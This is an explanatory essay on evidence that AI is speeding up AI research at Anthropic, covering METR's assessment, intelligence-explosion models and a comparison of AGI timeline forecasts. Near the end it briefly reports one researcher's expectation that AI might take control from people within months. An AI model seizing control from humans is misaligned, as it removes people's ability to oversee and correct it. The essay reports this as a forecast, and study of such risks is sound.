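AI is probably speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's help with research was the main reason. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Research gets harder as people and AI use up the easy ideas, so progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grows fast enough to outweigh this. In the most detailed published estimate, the two effects are almost equal.

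### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

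Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This ratio measures *AI research acceleration* only to the extent that AI caused the change. AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress runs than it did before AI contributed much to the research.

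The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is spread, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

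When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, about the same as the recent speed-up in Epoch AI's public index. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

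For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR's findings do not seem to match its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

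### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

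The redactions hid evidence but did not change METR's conclusions, which METR controlled. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors would probably welcome news that its models are improving faster. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

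Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their productivity by much more than two. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that one Anthropic staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

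A small experiment provides better evidence, though on a narrower question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot avoided the problem that spoiled METR's earlier trial, in which some developers refused to work without one. But it covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure, which is the kind of task AI does best.

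### Other explanations for the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's ongoing thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from reinforcement learning rather than from AI accelerating research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models may have made the same gain a year later, when their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. If AI had also sped up research across the industry, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

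This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since the earlier industry trend already included OpenAI's speed-up. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The index doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict a lasting change in its slope. METR bases its case that AI has since become the main cause on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The estimate that progress has sped up is therefore much better supported than the estimate that 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

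### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
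2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Earlier signs suggested that it was close. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2x. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2x and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July,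 but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the evidence is borderline. METR compared the current pace with the average since March 2024, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly for part of that period, which would make the ratio look larger. The policy's loose wording favours Cotra, since Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

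### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity

Before METR counted Anthropic's newest internal models, the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times, according to Mowshowitz. To speed up progress that much, AI would have had to make Anthropic's researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress.

Suppose again that effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more training computation and threefold from better methods. If progress were 1.7 times as fast, effective compute would grow by a factor of 12^1.7, or about 68, each year. Training computation would still grow only fourfold, so better methods would have to provide a 17-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.6 times as fast as the normal threefold gain.

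Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. One simple model, which Greenblatt has used, is

speed of efficiency gains ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If research computation grows no faster than usual, making efficiency improve 2.6 times as fast takes about 5.6 times as much research labour. If researchers were only 1.7 times as productive, overall progress would speed up by 15%.

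Cotra similarly calculates that for the pace of progress to have doubled, labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, the gain needed to sustain the pace keeps growing, and Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, since large teams waste effort on coordination. The figure is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but the match is fairly weak evidence because Cotra's model is rough and the staff voted by emoji.

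These calculations assume that research computation didn't speed up too. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to let them run more experiments. In the model above, tripling labour alone makes efficiency improve 1.8 times as fast, while tripling research computation as well makes it improve three times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra computation cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

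METR's finding about training computation doesn't obviously settle the matter, because experiments need computation too. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computation because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration would depend on spending that can't keep growing so fast.

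### When does the loop accelerate?

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. If AI becomes twice as efficient, it does twice as much research in a month. But the next doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, because the easiest improvements have gone. Let Q be all the research done so far, E the AI's efficiency, and r the number of times E doubles whenever Q doubles:

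E ∝ Q^r

To double E again, Q must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The AI is now working twice as fast, so the time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 exactly when **r > 1**, and progress then accelerates. The table shows one case on each side of the threshold, with the first doubling taking a year in both.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
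|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |
| r = 0.75 | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 24 months |

With r at 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in just under five years, though it would reach some physical limit first. With r at 0.75, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. AI does all the research in both cases, so automating research isn't enough to make progress accelerate indefinitely.

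### Efficiency and capability

In practice, people still do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, allows for this. It defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no growth in computing power or human staff. The level of AI technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

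Here R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Better AI raises R in two ways. It becomes more *efficient*, doing more research per unit of computation on the tasks it can already do, and this grows as A^η. It also becomes more *capable*, so that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). An explosion requires both to happen fast enough:

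λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If AI improves only in efficiency, it finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If AI improves only in capability, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

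Tadepalli estimates both quantities from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold. Dividing their growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which plays the same role as r. Tadepalli then uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

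An efficiency return of 1.07 technically allows an explosion, but a very gradual one. In the simple model with AI doing all the research, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold gain would take just over eight years, compared with ten at a constant pace.

The true return could easily be much higher or lower, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is growing. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The efficiency return would be 0.8 at Ho's low estimate of twofold annual growth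 and 2.7 at Ho's best guess of tenfold. However, Ho's figures are for training, and the model's input should be the cost of running AI.

The model also leaves out the computation used in experiments, and accounting for it could slow the loop. But the model could also underestimate the speedup, because it counts AI with better research judgment than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Other forecasters expect such AI to speed up research a great deal.

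### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated in September that the loop in which AI speeds up its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But Naam argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, as OpenAI's data on its own agents indicate, and that impressive gains in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

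METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the best reply to that last point. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. But Naam's claim was about whether the acceleration feeds itself, and a year of progress at nearly double the pace at one company can't establish that.

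The evidence on bottlenecks is also mixed. Some economists think extra research labour achieves little unless computation grows equally fast. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this strong view has failed, because AI roughly doubled the pace while growth in computation did not speed up. The argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its research computation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Davidson still thinks computation could become a limit later, especially if many new algorithms work only in larger training runs.

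Cotra's arithmetic partly supports Naam on diminishing returns. If AI has made research labour ten times as productive but progress has only doubled, most of the extra labour has gone into overcoming other limits. The loop can still be strong if small improvements in AI bring very large gains in labour, and Davidson thinks recent experience shows that they do. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation, and that one possibility, that progress has become easier, would also strengthen the loop. But it would do so only if the easier gains continued, and a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would be weak evidence about the next few years.

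Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to make the next one come much sooner. The wait would hardly shorten at an efficiency return of 1.07, but at 2.5, near the top of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would take about a third less time than the last. Davidson finds the evidence for an explosion far from overwhelming and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project, but still expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the acceleration then stops.

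Better data on efficiency would do the most to settle the dispute. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, almost twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are among the figures that Anthropic redacted.

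## When do forecasters expect AI to match human cognition?

Forecasts range from 2027 to well into the next century. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027. In spring 2026, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave 2050 as the date when AI would beat top specialists at 90% of non-physical work. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date when machines would be able to do every task, and 2116 as the date when they would be able to do every job. Different definitions explain part of this spread, but people who answered almost the same question have also given dates decades apart.

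### Extending a trend to a date

The simplest method is to extend METR's time horizons until they reach a length that seems to amount to human-level work. Take an illustrative horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could measure reliably in spring 2026. Suppose AI matches a professional once it can do a 2,000-hour task, which is a year of full-time work. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 125:

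log2(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings

At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, this takes 49 months from April 2026, or until May 2030. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, it takes 25 months, or until May 2028.

One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans on horizons continuing to double about every four months, as they have since 2024, because "you can put it on a calendar".

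The choice of 2,000 hours is arbitrary, and other choices give other dates:

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | April 2028 | April 2027 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | May 2030 | May 2028 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | April 2031 | November 2028 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | April 2032 | May 2029 |

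At the faster rate, raising the requirement from a month of work to ten years of work delays the date by only about two years. Two other adjustments together add a similar delay. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings. If AI is 33 times worse at real work, as Naam estimates, that adds another five. With both adjustments, AI would reach the 2,000-hour target in mid-2030 at the faster rate and mid-2034 at the slower one.

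Nobody knows what horizon human-level work requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, had assumed that AI could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reached three years. In April he cut this to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues said they didn't know what horizon the job required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

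Forecasters can extend other trends instead. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight, but warns that revenue trends often change and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

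In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well models did on over 6,000 text-based office tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. A rough calculation that assumes the odds of success keep growing at the same rate gives about 93% for mid-2030, within that range.

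The length of task that AI can complete also depends heavily on the kind of work. In spring 2024, models could already manage most 90-minute office tasks, while METR's estimate for Claude 3 Opus on software tasks was about four minutes. But success on the office tasks only required work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is well short of what a good professional produces. Mertens and colleagues' date of 2030 is therefore for adequate office work, and is little guide to when AI will match experts.

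### How the AI Futures model works

A plain extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project built its model to include this, as a loop with four steps:

1. More training computation and better methods raise a company's effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines how much of the company's coding AI can do, and how good the AI's research taste is.
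3. AI agents and human programmers together supply coding labour. Combined with computing power, this labour produces experiments, and research taste determines how much the company learns from them.
4. The lessons make training more efficient, which raises effective compute again, though each further gain is harder to find.

Lifland and colleagues describe three settings that control how coding labour grows: how much AI speeds up programmers today, how capable AI must be to replace them all, and whether AI masters the tasks it can't yet do gradually or nearly all at once.

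Each author enters a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and the model simulates many possible futures from those ranges, producing a spread of dates. All the dates are based on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In August the group also added a delay to the loop, because a better training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it. This made very fast accelerations less likely in the model.

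The dates depend heavily on when AI can replace the programmers, the milestone that the group calls an Automated Coder. Because the required time horizon was so uncertain, Lifland and colleagues introduced a method in August based on *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

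months remaining = T × log2((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time T of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizons, but its current value is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. With that starting value and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula gives January 2027. METR's study of developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low. With a starting value of 1.2 in August and Kokotajlo's doubling time, the formula gives spring 2029.

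The group also tried using revenue to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year (the *mode*), but their median forecasts were later. Many readers mistook the scenario for the group's central forecast. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still have a later median, if the years after 2027 together carry more than half the probability.

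*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, reports that at publication Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

During 2025 the group's dates moved later, and during 2026 they moved earlier again. These are the medians of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, for an Automated Coder:

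| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements were the main reason for the change in April. METR had published its larger set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

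In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that speed, the scenario's year of acceleration would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computation and staff to slow, which would push the dates back, but they also expected AI's help with research to bring them forward.

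### The forecast of 10 November

Three months after the August update, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now every author thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

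METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

They used several methods to turn this into a date for a SAR:

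| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI research becomes self-sustaining | some time in 2027 |
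| Keep only the AI Futures simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on figures from one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, or if Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several dates will be wrong in the same direction. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution was below 1.5-fold, and the simulations that match that figure would give later dates.

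The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the rare futures in their model that had a 1.7-fold speed-up. In a typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still mostly helps people do research. When they kept only the futures that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

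Their central claim doesn't depend on the February date, since the other methods still give 2027 or 2028. But those methods extrapolate from a year of unusually fast progress, which is too short a period to show how long that pace will last.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Other forecasters rely on their own judgment or combine the judgments of many people. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

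AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences in its 2023 round. It asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being feasible, and others for the probability that it would be feasible by a given year. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one forecast for each milestone. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For machines that could do every occupation, the 10% and 50% dates were 2037 and 2116.

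The median year gives a false impression of precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead. It combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and finds a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey behind the headline date of 2047 can therefore also support the claim that full automation is unlikely by 2048.

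More than 1,000 researchers took part in the December 2024 round. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. The previous round gave an earlier date, 2047, for AI to do *every* task, including proving theorems. The two rounds had different respondents, so no one necessarily held both views, but the results suggest that researchers' answers depend on whether they picture a particular achievement or an abstract one. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, though Todd notes that the result still lacks formal validation.

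Smaller surveys have found much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who made predictions around the end of 2024. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They answered a question, worded almost exactly as in the AI Impacts survey, about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

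In February 2026, leaders and researchers attending a summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. A commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

### The LEAP panel

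The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about AI every few months. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also includes *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

Under LEAP's unusually exact definition, AGI must outperform the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's median forecast was 2050 in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to Jason Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can grade AGI forecasts.

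*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

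LEAP gave panellists three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, *say* that each was the closest match. LEAP's wording led readers to think that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while thinking its probability is close to zero. After the pseudonymous critic titotal and others raised the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the description in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

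### Forecasting sites, company heads and individuals

Public forecasting sites combine predictions from anyone who wants to join. Sarma and colleagues found that in early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on growth in computing power were in the 2030s. These sites use their own definitions of AGI. A popular question on Metaculus, one of the best-known sites, requires a general AI to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, among other things, so the answer partly depends on progress in robotics.

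Professional forecasters have since moved their predictions earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that in November Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The heads of the leading AI companies have expected AGI to arrive soon for longer than outside forecasters have. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this was a goal for a research team rather than a forecast. All three executives benefit if investors believe them,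 but they have also seen unreleased models that outside forecasters haven't.

Some forecasters don't specify what would count as success. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the following twelve months with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

Several people published new dates in November 2026 in response to METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mowshowitz thought the general move towards earlier dates was in the right direction and much of it was a late reaction to older evidence, but worried that some people were going too far. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI might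 take control from people within six to twelve months.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

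Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. This is earlier than Erdil's forecast in 2025, which was still multiple decades away, partly because Erdil expected automated research to run short of computing power for experiments.

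### Rejecting the question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the date when AGI, or human-level AI, arrives would matter little, even if everyone agreed on what it meant. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations have to find out how to use it and people need time to trust it with important work. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) they add that no level of capability would set off a sudden change.

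This is a good argument about hospitals, courts and government offices, where adoption is slow. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can put a new model to work as soon as it has trained it. If AI does speed up its own development, the acceleration could be well under way before most employers have adopted the new models. So Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy is compatible with an early date for a SAR, though they would dispute how much we can infer from the date.

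### The forecasts compared

| Who, and when | Milestone | Central date | Spread or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| 774 AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, on the same terms | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Mostly early-career AI workers, around the end of 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2030 | 90% of them expected it by 2040 |
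| Heads of three AI companies, by April 2025 | AGI | by about 2030 | — |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | None | None | Economic effects over decades |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Mean of 2034 |
| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI, with various definitions | 2030s | — |
| LEAP panel, April to May 2026 | Better than the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050 | — |
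| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 80% range: January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 80% range: January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 80% range: June 2027 to October 2070 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 |
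| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | 2031 in its previous forecast |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | after 2027 | Just under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 | — |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 20% for AI better than any expert before 2029 |

### Why the dates differ

Definitions account for some of the differences between the forecasts in the table. An Automated Coder only has to write software, while a machine that can do every occupation also has to do physical work such as fixing roofs. But LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI are similar milestones, since both concern work that doesn't need a body and set the standard at top human specialists. TED-AI is, if anything, harder to reach, yet the LEAP panel's median is 2050, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters give TED-AI a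 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

Timing explains part of that difference, since the LEAP survey closed in May, before most of the year's results in mathematics and six months before METR's assessment. But it can't explain all of it, because in April Kokotajlo already expected an Automated Coder by mid-2028 and Lifland by mid-2030, and both thought TED-AI would follow much sooner than 2050.

The choice of respondents affects the forecast at least as much as the choice of milestone. AI Impacts and the survey that Epoch AI describes used nearly the same wording, about a year apart, and got 2047 and 2030 respectively. Neither group of respondents is a neutral sample of informed opinion. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join forecasting contests about it or attend summits on its dangers, which makes those groups' forecasts earlier. The AI Impacts sample is broader, but researchers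 can publish at a conference without thinking about long-range forecasts, and many respondents may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

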